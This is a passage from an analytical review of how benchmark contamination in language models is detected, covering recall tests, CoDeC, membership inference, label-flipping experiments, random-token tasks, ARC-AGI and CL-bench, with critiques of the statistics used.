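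The zero-shot figures are probably too low as well, because they come from a version of the test with no instruction. The prompt contained only a label and the start of an item, so some of the jump at 25 demonstrations must come from showing GPT-4 what to do. Adding an instruction that named the dataset and asked for the exact ending made a difference mainly when there were no demonstrations.

The DBpedia result is better evidence of recall, because GPT-4 reproduced about 53% of the endings, and the end of an encyclopedia abstract is usually harder to guess than the answer to a pronoun puzzle. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole rise across the four datasets. The study therefore shows that demonstrations can raise recall in one model, and it is when they do that contamination could inflate the in-context gain.

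The recall test doesn't show whether memorisation actually inflated the gain, because GPT-4 is given the label and has to produce the text, the reverse of the benchmark task. GPT-4 could have learned a DBpedia abstract from Wikipedia itself, without seeing the category that the dataset assigns to it.

### Does recall explain the higher accuracy?

Golchin and colleagues also measured GPT-4's accuracy on the same items with ordinary few-shot prompts and compared it with recall at each number of demonstrations.

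| Dataset | Recall with 200 demonstrations | Accuracy as demonstrations increase | Correlation of accuracy with recall | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 75% | Rises | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TREC | About 40% | Rises | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| DBpedia | About 53% | Rises | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RTE | 24% | Falls | −0.30 | −0.50 |

They call the first three correlations very strong. But the test used only five numbers of demonstrations, so each correlation appears to rest on five points. With so few, a correlation has to be large before it means anything. The 5% significance level corresponds to t = 3.18 with three degrees of freedom, which gives

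r = 3.18 / √(3.18² + 3) = 0.88

DBpedia's correlation is right at the threshold for significance, and TREC's falls below it when only exact matches count. The paper's figures for TREC are also inconsistent. It gives a correlation of 0.91, which would mean that recall explains 83% of the variation in accuracy, but an appendix reports 65% (R² = 0.65). If the appendix is correct, the correlation is about 0.81, which isn't significant either.

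Even a significant correlation would be weak evidence here, because any two quantities that rise with the number of demonstrations will correlate with each other. Suppose recall is 15% without demonstrations and 53% at every other setting, roughly as on DBpedia. Suppose also that an imaginary model has memorised none of the data, and its accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, 95%, 95% and 96% because the demonstrations make the task clearer. The correlation between the two series is 0.95. When recall jumps once and then levels off, the five points provide little more information than a comparison of no demonstrations with some.

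WNLI's perfect correlation has an even simpler explanation. To finish the sentence about Pete without remembering it, GPT-4 has to work out who "he" is, which is also what the WNLI task requires, so demonstrations that help with one should help with the other. Golchin and colleagues attribute the entire improvement on WNLI to memorisation because R² is 1.00, but R² measures how closely two series move together and can't establish that one causes the other.

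They also suggest that demonstrations improve accuracy only once recall reaches about 40%. Three datasets are at or above that level and only RTE, at 24%, is below it, so the evidence for a threshold depends on RTE, and the threshold could be anywhere between 24% and 40%. RTE is also a problem for the theory because its accuracy fell with more demonstrations even though recall rose.

GPT-4 was more accurate on items it could reproduce than on the others. This was already true without demonstrations, so reproducible items may just be easier, perhaps because they are shorter or more predictable. A more informative test would be whether demonstrations improved accuracy more on items that GPT-4 could reproduce only with demonstrations than on items it never reproduced. If the extra recall caused the in-context gain, most of the gain should be on the first group.

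### Adding an example and measuring confidence

The method of Zawalski and colleagues, called CoDeC, never asks the model to write anything. It needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of a text. The tester computes the average log probability of an item's tokens, puts another item from the same dataset in front, and computes it again:

Δ = average log probability with the added item − average log probability without it

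The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If 150 questions out of 1,000 become harder for the model to predict, the score is 15%. Zawalski and colleagues used one added item at a time and repeated this with five random choices. They ignored the first ten tokens of each text so that the switch from one text to the next would not affect the score.

In one example, the researchers gave Pythia 1.4B a GSM8K problem about the number of boys and girls in a class. Putting a different problem about ticket prices in front made most of the tokens easier to predict. Pythia had not trained on GSM8K, so the added problem gave it information about the kind of text to predict. The researchers then tried a physics abstract from the Pile, which Pythia had trained on. Putting another physics abstract in front made nearly every token harder to predict. The researchers think that added examples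 teach the model little about a familiar dataset and disrupt the word sequences it has memorised.

CoDeC was tested on 13 models whose training data is public. The usual measure is AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. CoDeC's AUC was 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three older methods based on the model's loss.

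This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two groups differ in more than whether the models had seen them. The training datasets were large collections of web text, code and Wikipedia articles. The unseen ones were mostly benchmarks, along with a few books, news articles, product reviews and files from the researchers' own computers. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, removed this difference by comparing training text from the Pile with held-out text from the same sources. They tested four sources on four sizes of Pythia. CoDeC reported contamination for both the training and the held-out text every time, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases.

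Zawalski and colleagues followed OLMo 7B through its training and found that its CoDeC scores had nearly reached their final values after 10,000 of 477,000 steps. By then the model had processed only about 2% of its training text, so it could not yet have processed most of the sampled passages, let alone memorised them. The score must therefore largely reflect familiarity with a type of text, which makes CoDeC closer to a test for task contamination than for test-item contamination. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data.

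There is good evidence that CoDeC measures familiarity. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets of many kinds, the scores rose above 90% each time. Each dataset stayed the same, so its type can't explain the change. Fine-tuning Pythia on part of MMLU also raised the score for MMLU questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### What CoDeC found in open-weight models

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. In the paper they regard 60% to 80% as ambiguous, while their project page now puts the lower limit at 40%. Most of the more than 40 models in the paper scored below 80% on the benchmarks. The project page has newer results, including these:

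| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 88% | 87% | 76% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51% | 36% | 55% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87% | 81% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 56% | 46% | 64% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 58% | 42% | 38% | 86% |

Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond are sets of very hard questions for experts. The first covers many unrelated subjects, which alone can raise the score because a question on one subject gives little information about a question on another. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models on the same benchmark. By that standard, Scout and MiniMax-M2.7 stand out on LiveCodeBench, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus stands out on AIME 2024. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the score has a standard error of about 6 points, and 86% isn't clearly above the 80% line.

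Qwen 2.5 allows a rare check of CoDeC against what a developer has disclosed about its training data. Its developers deliberately trained on GSM8K's practice questions but removed those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. For the smallest instruction-tuned model in the comparison, with 1.5 billion parameters, the CoDeC score was 100% on the practice questions and 27% on the test questions. This is the best evidence that CoDeC can sometimes distinguish two parts of one benchmark, but it is hard to reconcile with the MMLU experiment, in which training on some questions made the others look contaminated too.

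The method has a more serious limitation with the larger Qwen 2.5 models. On the same practice questions, the base models scored 99% with 1.5 billion parameters, 68% with 7 billion, 70% with 14 billion and 45% with 72 billion. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models depend less on memorised patterns, which may be right. But if the 72-billion-parameter model trained on the practice questions, as the smaller models did, the paper's thresholds would label a dataset uncontaminated even though the developers say they used it. A low score for a large model is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark was not in its training data.

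The test also gives false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. It has had so much chat and reasoning training that it tends to end plain text and start a dialogue, and its confidence fell even when the added example was identical to the text being tested.

Zawalski and colleagues also draw a doubtful conclusion about other developers. Because most model families scored about the same on GSM8K's practice and test questions, the researchers suggest that any developers who used the practice questions made little or no effort to remove overlaps with the test. But the Pile and MMLU results show that CoDeC can give similar scores to seen and unseen parts of a dataset, so the test questions may not have leaked.

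### Can both results be true?

One study found that demonstrations from a familiar dataset help a model reproduce it, while the other found that they make the model less confident. These results are compatible because a model can assign a lower average probability to a text and still become more likely to write it out correctly.

GPT-4 ran at temperature zero in the recall test, so whether it reproduced an ending depended only on the right token coming first at each step, by however small a margin. CoDeC averages over all the tokens, including those that the model would have got right anyway. Take an invented ending of ten tokens, nine of them easy and one hard:

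| | Nine easy tokens | One hard token | Average log probability | Ending reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 99% each | 40%, while a wrong token has 45% | −0.10 | No |
| With demonstrations | 90% each | 60% | −0.15 | Yes |

The demonstrations lower the model's confidence in nine tokens and make the hard token its top prediction. CoDeC would count the drop in average confidence as a sign of contamination, and Golchin and colleagues would count the ending as newly recalled.

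The studies also used different numbers of examples. Zawalski and colleagues found that models' confidence on text from their training data dropped with the first example, then slowly recovered as more were added, up to four. Golchin and colleagues went straight from 0 to 25. If the recovery continues, 25 examples might leave a model more confident than it was with none, but neither study tested numbers between 4 and 25.

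A third reason may be that the demonstrations in the recall test served as instructions for GPT-4, which is a chat model. CoDeC scores the text without needing the model to follow instructions, so it doesn't measure any benefit from them.

Neither study shows whether contamination inflates or shrinks the gain in accuracy (the sign of dk − d0 in the earlier formula). Zawalski and colleagues recommend scoring only the question text, so their method gives little evidence of whether the model remembers the answers. They note that a model can be familiar with a benchmark's questions without having seen the solutions, and its accuracy may not be inflated in that case. A direct test on the matched *Hubble* models could measure the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy.

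### How far can anyone detect training data from outside?

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method is to check whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested a range of methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, using models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. The methods barely beat random guessing in most settings. One reason is that the models had gone through an enormous amount of text only a few times, so any single document left little trace. The other is that seen and unseen texts are hard to tell apart, since a new document shares many phrases with old ones.

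Earlier studies looked more successful because their comparisons were flawed. A popular test set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as seen data and text from after 2023 as unseen data. A program can separate these by the events they mention, without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by sampling texts that came just before or after a chosen point in a model's training. It also trains classifiers on the text alone to test whether they can tell the two groups apart.

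*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest controlled test. The researchers matched seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, until a classifier given only the text did no better than chance at telling them apart. They then ran 18 detection methods on the OLMo 2 models. The best averaged an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, which is more than the 0.18 gap between chance and the best average.

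Curated maths data such as GSM8K was much easier to detect than other text. On the training stage that included GSM8K, the best simple method reached an AUC of 0.85 with the largest model. A tester who used this method to judge questions one at a time would still make many errors.

Methods that need more compute have limits too. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) compares the suspect model with many reference models trained for the purpose. This approach worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

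Combining weak signals from many texts is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference can succeed on language models only when the tester has multiple documents to test together. This suits benchmarks, which contain hundreds or thousands of questions. But the tester usually also needs a second set of questions that is just like the first and that the model has certainly not seen.

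Zarzecki and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on that second set. LLM Dataset Inference, a method of this kind, was right in 28 of 32 Pile cases when it had held-out text from the same sources, while CoDeC was right in 16. It became unreliable when they used it to tell which split of a benchmark a model had trained on, because ordinary differences between the splits registered as signs of training. A variant that generates its own comparison texts was right in only 12 of the 32 Pile cases, apparently because a benchmark is too small to train a good generator. Across all 25 models in the study, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

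*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two problems behind such results. An audit is invalid if its clean comparison set differs from the suspect one, so a positive result may not be evidence of contamination. An audit is underpowered if it has too few questions to detect a leak of realistic size, which means it may find nothing even when the data has leaked. Adding questions would fix the second problem but not the first.

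Later training can also make a leak harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests on a model fine-tuned on benchmark questions and then trained with reinforcement learning. A detector based on word-for-word reproduction had an AUC of about 54%, close to chance. The AUC of a second detector, based on the model's outputs, fell from 57% to 53% during reinforcement learning. A method that used a reference model still reached 88% early in that training, so evidence of the leak remained, but an outsider would need a suitable reference model to find it.

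The most convincing evidence is a long, word-for-word reproduction of text nobody could guess, like the three consecutive MMLU questions that Baidu's base model wrote out. Li and Flanigan's extraction check is much weaker because it accepted any plausible example of the task. Golchin and colleagues argue that if a model as capable as GPT-4 can't complete an item, the item was probably not in its training data, but models memorise only part of that data.

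CoDeC and most membership inference methods need token probabilities, so testers are largely limited to completion probes when a model returns only text. These probes are not always reliable. Golchin and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its safety filters blocked it from reproducing dataset items, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not follow the required format when given many demonstrations.

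## Testing in-context learning on tasks the model cannot have seen

Outsiders can rarely prove that a benchmark was in a model's training data, so some researchers try to design tests where it doesn't matter. They make the right answer depend on a rule that exists only in the prompt. A model could then recall the entire dataset and still answer incorrectly, so any score above the baseline must depend at least partly on the prompt.

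### Four ways to change the task

The weakest design keeps the test questions and picks the demonstrations' labels by coin toss:

```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes are stale.
Label: positive

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Label: negative

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label:
```

The tester still counts "negative" as correct, so a model can score well just by recognising the task. This design can show that a model isn't learning from the labels, but it doesn't give the model anything to learn.

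Flipped labels make the prompt and the model's training disagree:

```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes are stale.
Label: positive

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: negative

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label:
```

The prompt's rule gives "positive", while recall and ordinary English both give "negative". Scores between the extremes are easy to misread. Suppose a model judges sentiment correctly with probability a, and follows the flipped labels on a share f of the reviews. Marked by the flipped rule, its score is

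score = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

Suppose a model judges a fraction a of reviews correctly and follows flipped labels on a fraction f of reviews. If a is 0.9, the model scores 10% when it never follows the flipped labels, 90% when it always does, and 50% when it follows them half the time, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model is guessing. With ordinary labels, it scores 90% whatever f is. The gap between the two scores is (1 − f) × (2a − 1), so a gap of 20 points would mean that the model ignored the flipped labels on a quarter of the reviews.

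Meaningless labels remove the conflict:

```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes are stale.
Label: foo

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: bar

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label:
```

Failure is more informative with labels like "foo" than with flipped labels, which a sensible reader might take for mistakes. But a model that succeeds may have learned only that "foo" stands for negative, and could do the rest of the task from memory.

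Inventing both the rule and the material closes that gap:

```
tavo mip rel -> mip
sund gar pell -> gar
dro fen kith -> fen
lum osk brae ->
```

The answer is "osk", the middle word. No dataset contains it, but the model still uses general skills from training, such as noticing that the answer always appears in the list.

### What the label experiments found

In 2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* made a strong case that models use demonstrations to recognize tasks they already know. It reports results for 12 "models", which are six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each used in two ways. The "direct" method picks the most probable label given the text, and the "channel" method picks the label that makes the text most probable. Across 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points,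 with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Demonstrations usually improve performance even when all their labels are wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it got from correctly labeled demonstrations. In classification, though, wrong labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 10 points.

Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Swapping the demonstrations' texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points. These words were also paired with the texts at random, so unlike "foo" and "bar" above, they gave the model no rule to learn. The demonstrations seemed to work mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from. A model can use that information only if it already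 knows the task, which is what we would expect if few-shot scores depended on task contamination.

Random labels reduce accuracy only slightly, partly because of a floor effect. Several of the direct models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. A model that scores 55% on a two-way task can drop only about 5 points before it reaches chance, however closely it was following the labels. The floor effect doesn't fully explain the result, because in other set-ups the demonstrations improved accuracy a lot and most of that improvement remained with random labels.

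*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested whether GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM could learn a consistent rule from examples. Small models ignored flipped labels and stuck to the ordinary meanings of the words, while large ones could override those meanings. The ability to use meaningless labels also appeared mainly in larger models. The largest could even do linear classification, where the inputs are lists of numbers, the label depends on which side of a boundary they fall, and knowing what words mean doesn't help.

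Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. Recognition alone gave respectable scores but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas task learning improved with both. This explains much of the disagreement between the results, since an experiment with mostly small models and 16 demonstrations would mainly measure recognition.

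*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that the labels mattered in smaller models too, including LLaMA and Falcon. It compares ordinary and flipped labels, using as many demonstrations as the set-up allowed and averaging over 100 runs. Where a model beat guessing with ordinary labels, it usually did significantly worse with flipped ones. Flipping also changed the models' confidence in their predictions, so they were evidently responding to the labels. In terms of the formula, f was above zero but usually below 1, meaning that even a long prompt did not fully replace what the models had learned in training.

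Instruction tuning complicates such tests on today's chat models. In the experiments on PaLM and GPT-3, it strengthened the models' use of the prompt's rule, but it increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. A chat model might therefore fail a flipped-label test that it could pass if the labels were "foo" and "bar".

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities competed during pre-training and that models did worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger. Combining two small models adaptively produced better results than one model more than twice as large.

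### Tasks built from random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built tasks from randomly chosen tokens, so that the sequences could not plausibly be in any training text. They ran 1,000 prompts per task on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and on several Llama 3 models.

In the copying task, a random string comes before a target token. The string appears again after some unrelated tokens, and the model has to supply the target. In the sorting task, each list contains one of two marker tokens, and the marker determines the label. In the position task, which resembles the "osk" prompt, the model has to pick the word at a fixed place in a list of four.

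| Task | Chance score | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ten-token string | About 0% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Copying, with a different ten-token gap inside the string each time | About 0% | 45.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Sorting, marker alone | 50% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Sorting, marker among ten distractors | 50% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 71.8% |
| Position, first word | 25% | 61.9% | 77.8% | 87.8% |
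| Position, second word | 25% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Position, third word | 25% | 23.3% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Position, last word | 25% | 62.6% | 90.1% | 99.1% |

(The chance scores assume that the model picks at random from the two labels or the four words.)

The near-perfect scores on plain copying and sorting can't come from leaked answers. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation. They attribute the opposite view to Golchin and colleagues, who found that demonstrations increased recall. Niu and colleagues don't dispute that contamination is common, and they accept that much of what earlier papers called in-context learning was probably sophisticated memorisation.

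The ability was limited on the position task. On the two middle positions, Pythia 12B scored about what it would have by copying one of the four words at random. It had learned to copy a word from the list but not which one, although the rule can be stated in one short sentence. Llama 3.1 8B did only somewhat better.

Niu and colleagues also argue that the models were not running a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that works the same way on any symbols. Pythia copied common tokens more reliably than rare ones. The researchers estimated how common a token was from its number in the model's vocabulary, since common sequences tend to get lower numbers. For the 12-billion-parameter model, that number had a correlation of −0.76 with copying accuracy. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but never closed.

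This is good evidence that copying depends on training statistics, but it doesn't show what kind of procedure the model uses. A model may represent a token poorly if the token was rare in its training data, and even a fully general copying procedure would then make mistakes.

Using random tokens also doesn't rule out practice during pre-training. Ordinary documents constantly repeat names, phrases and lines of code, so pre-training rewards copying from earlier in the text. These tests rule out recall of the answer, but no test of a trained model can rule out practice at every skill the answer requires.

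### ARC-AGI in 2026

The best-known few-shot test with hidden questions is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. People wrote all the puzzles, and each has a different rule. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

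Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline of 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025. By November 2026, the results list of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, showed a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2. Ten entries on the list have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%, which suggests that that test can no longer separate the best models.

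ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games without instructions. The model has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed on their first try.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
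| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra's higher score came from an adapter that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

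ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set by sending the puzzles to the developers' servers, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk that the puzzles could leak. A separate set of 120 puzzles is fully private, and contestants' systems have to solve it offline. The best score on that set was 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score in December 2026 was 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen. With 120 puzzles, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so chance can't explain much of the rise.

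Contest systems may not be doing in-context learning, however. The 2024 and 2025 winners used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each new puzzle's demonstrations, and Faisal credits the 2026 gains partly to test-time adaptation. The contest is therefore clean evidence of learning from a few examples, but not necessarily with fixed weights. The commercial results are closer to ordinary prompting, but with less protection against leaks. Since both kinds of system now score above 90%, leaked answers probably don't explain most of the progress.

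CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and no pre-training, provides another control. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, yet it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. So for at least some puzzles, the demonstrations contain enough information to find the rule without stored examples.

### Is practice with the format contamination?

Hidden puzzles can still have a familiar format. The model receives the grids as rows of digits, and ARC's own displays give each digit a colour. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have learned this colour mapping in training, and the researchers take its use as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the training data. They believe this exposure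 helps models solve the hidden puzzles, though they can't say by how much.

Whether this is task contamination depends on what counts as the task. If the task is "solve ARC puzzles", the 400 public training puzzles are examples of it, and a model trained on them fails Li and Flanigan's standard for zero-shot testing. If each puzzle's rule is a separate task, a new rule is a new task even if the digits look familiar. ARC's designers published the training puzzles to teach the format and the basic concepts, so they expected some practice. The team that won in 2025 went much further, using synthetic data heavily.

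Format practice seems best treated as a milder form of task contamination. It can't supply the answer to a puzzle with a new rule, so a high score still shows that the model inferred something from the demonstrations. But it makes a high ARC score weaker evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar tasks in general. If the hidden rules mostly recombine ideas from the public puzzles, a well-practised model has a short list of candidate rules to try, which a person seeing the grids for the first time lacks.

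The move to ARC-AGI-3 seemed at first to expose such narrow practice. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 7.8% on the new games. Yet Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the same model from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public games without changing its weights. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. (Games that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher reasoning setting, and the better score counted.)

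Most of the low score was therefore due to how the model kept track of the game, since better software would not have fixed a low score caused by unfamiliarity alone. Practice could still matter, because ARC-AGI-3 also has public games that developers could have trained later models on.

A more direct test would keep the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and change their appearance, for example by replacing the digits with arbitrary words. Any drop in scores would be a rough upper limit on how much familiarity with the format helps, because the clumsier notation could also make the puzzles harder.

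### Invented knowledge in long prompts

Most practical prompts contain documents instead of grids. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long contexts with 1,899 tasks about them. Some contexts are fictional, such as the legal system of an imaginary country. Others alter real facts or use obscure and very recent material. The model has to apply the information in the context, for example by deciding a case under the imaginary laws. Where a context contradicts real facts, knowledge from training can mislead the model.

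Without the context, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. In the earlier notation, the observed zero-shot score (T0 + d0) is almost zero, so nearly all of a model's score with the context comes from the prompt. With the context, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%.

All-or-nothing marking lowers these scores. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses any one of them fails. A model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would pass only about 25% of such tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). Failures tend to cluster, so GPT-5.1's actual rate may be lower than 92%, but its score of 23.7% doesn't mean that it absorbed only a quarter of the material. More than a third of its failed answers had formatting errors, though many of these had other errors too. It ignored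 relevant context in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62%.

The benchmark also does little to test learning from demonstrations, since three of its four categories state the rules or facts in words. The fourth asks the model to find patterns in data or work inside a simulated environment, which is closer to few-shot learning. It was the hardest category, with an average of 11.8%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their sources and found 71.6% in explicit statements and 2.0% in implicit examples. It also reports that twelve methods for helping models learn from the contexts gave limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

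The CL-bench scores come from models that their developers have since replaced. Given GPT-6.2's results on ARC, current models may no longer fail three-quarters of the tasks. The benchmark is also less protected now because Dou and colleagues published the data. A tester can check a newer model for leakage by repeating the test without the contexts. A score well above 1% would suggest leakage, but a low score would not rule out answers that the model recalls only when it sees the context.

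### Does the 2023 finding still hold?

Li and Flanigan found a significant lead over the majority baseline in only one of 51 model-dataset pairings with no demonstrated contamination. That finding no longer holds for few-shot learning in general. ARC puzzles have no useful majority answer, and a random guess at a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible colours has a one in 10^100 chance of being right. Leading models now solve more than 90% of the hidden puzzles. On CL-bench, even the 2025 models did far better with the prompt than without it.

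The broad claim was probably too strong in 2023 as well. Niu and colleagues' sorting task tested classification from demonstrations, using material that could not have leaked. Pythia 410M, much smaller than any model in Li and Flanigan's study, scored 97.5% on it against a baseline of 50%. Models of that period could learn some simple rules from a prompt, but they apparently couldn't work out from a few examples what makes a central banker's sentence dovish, which takes background knowledge as well as a rule.

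The finding may still be true in a narrower sense, with models doing better on established classification datasets than on equally hard new ones. Neither ARC nor CL-bench tests this. A model that solves hidden puzzles can learn from its prompt, but it may still answer a leaked benchmark question from memory. A good follow-up would compare ordinary labelling tasks written after a current model's cutoff with older tasks of the same difficulty, running both with real and meaningless labels.
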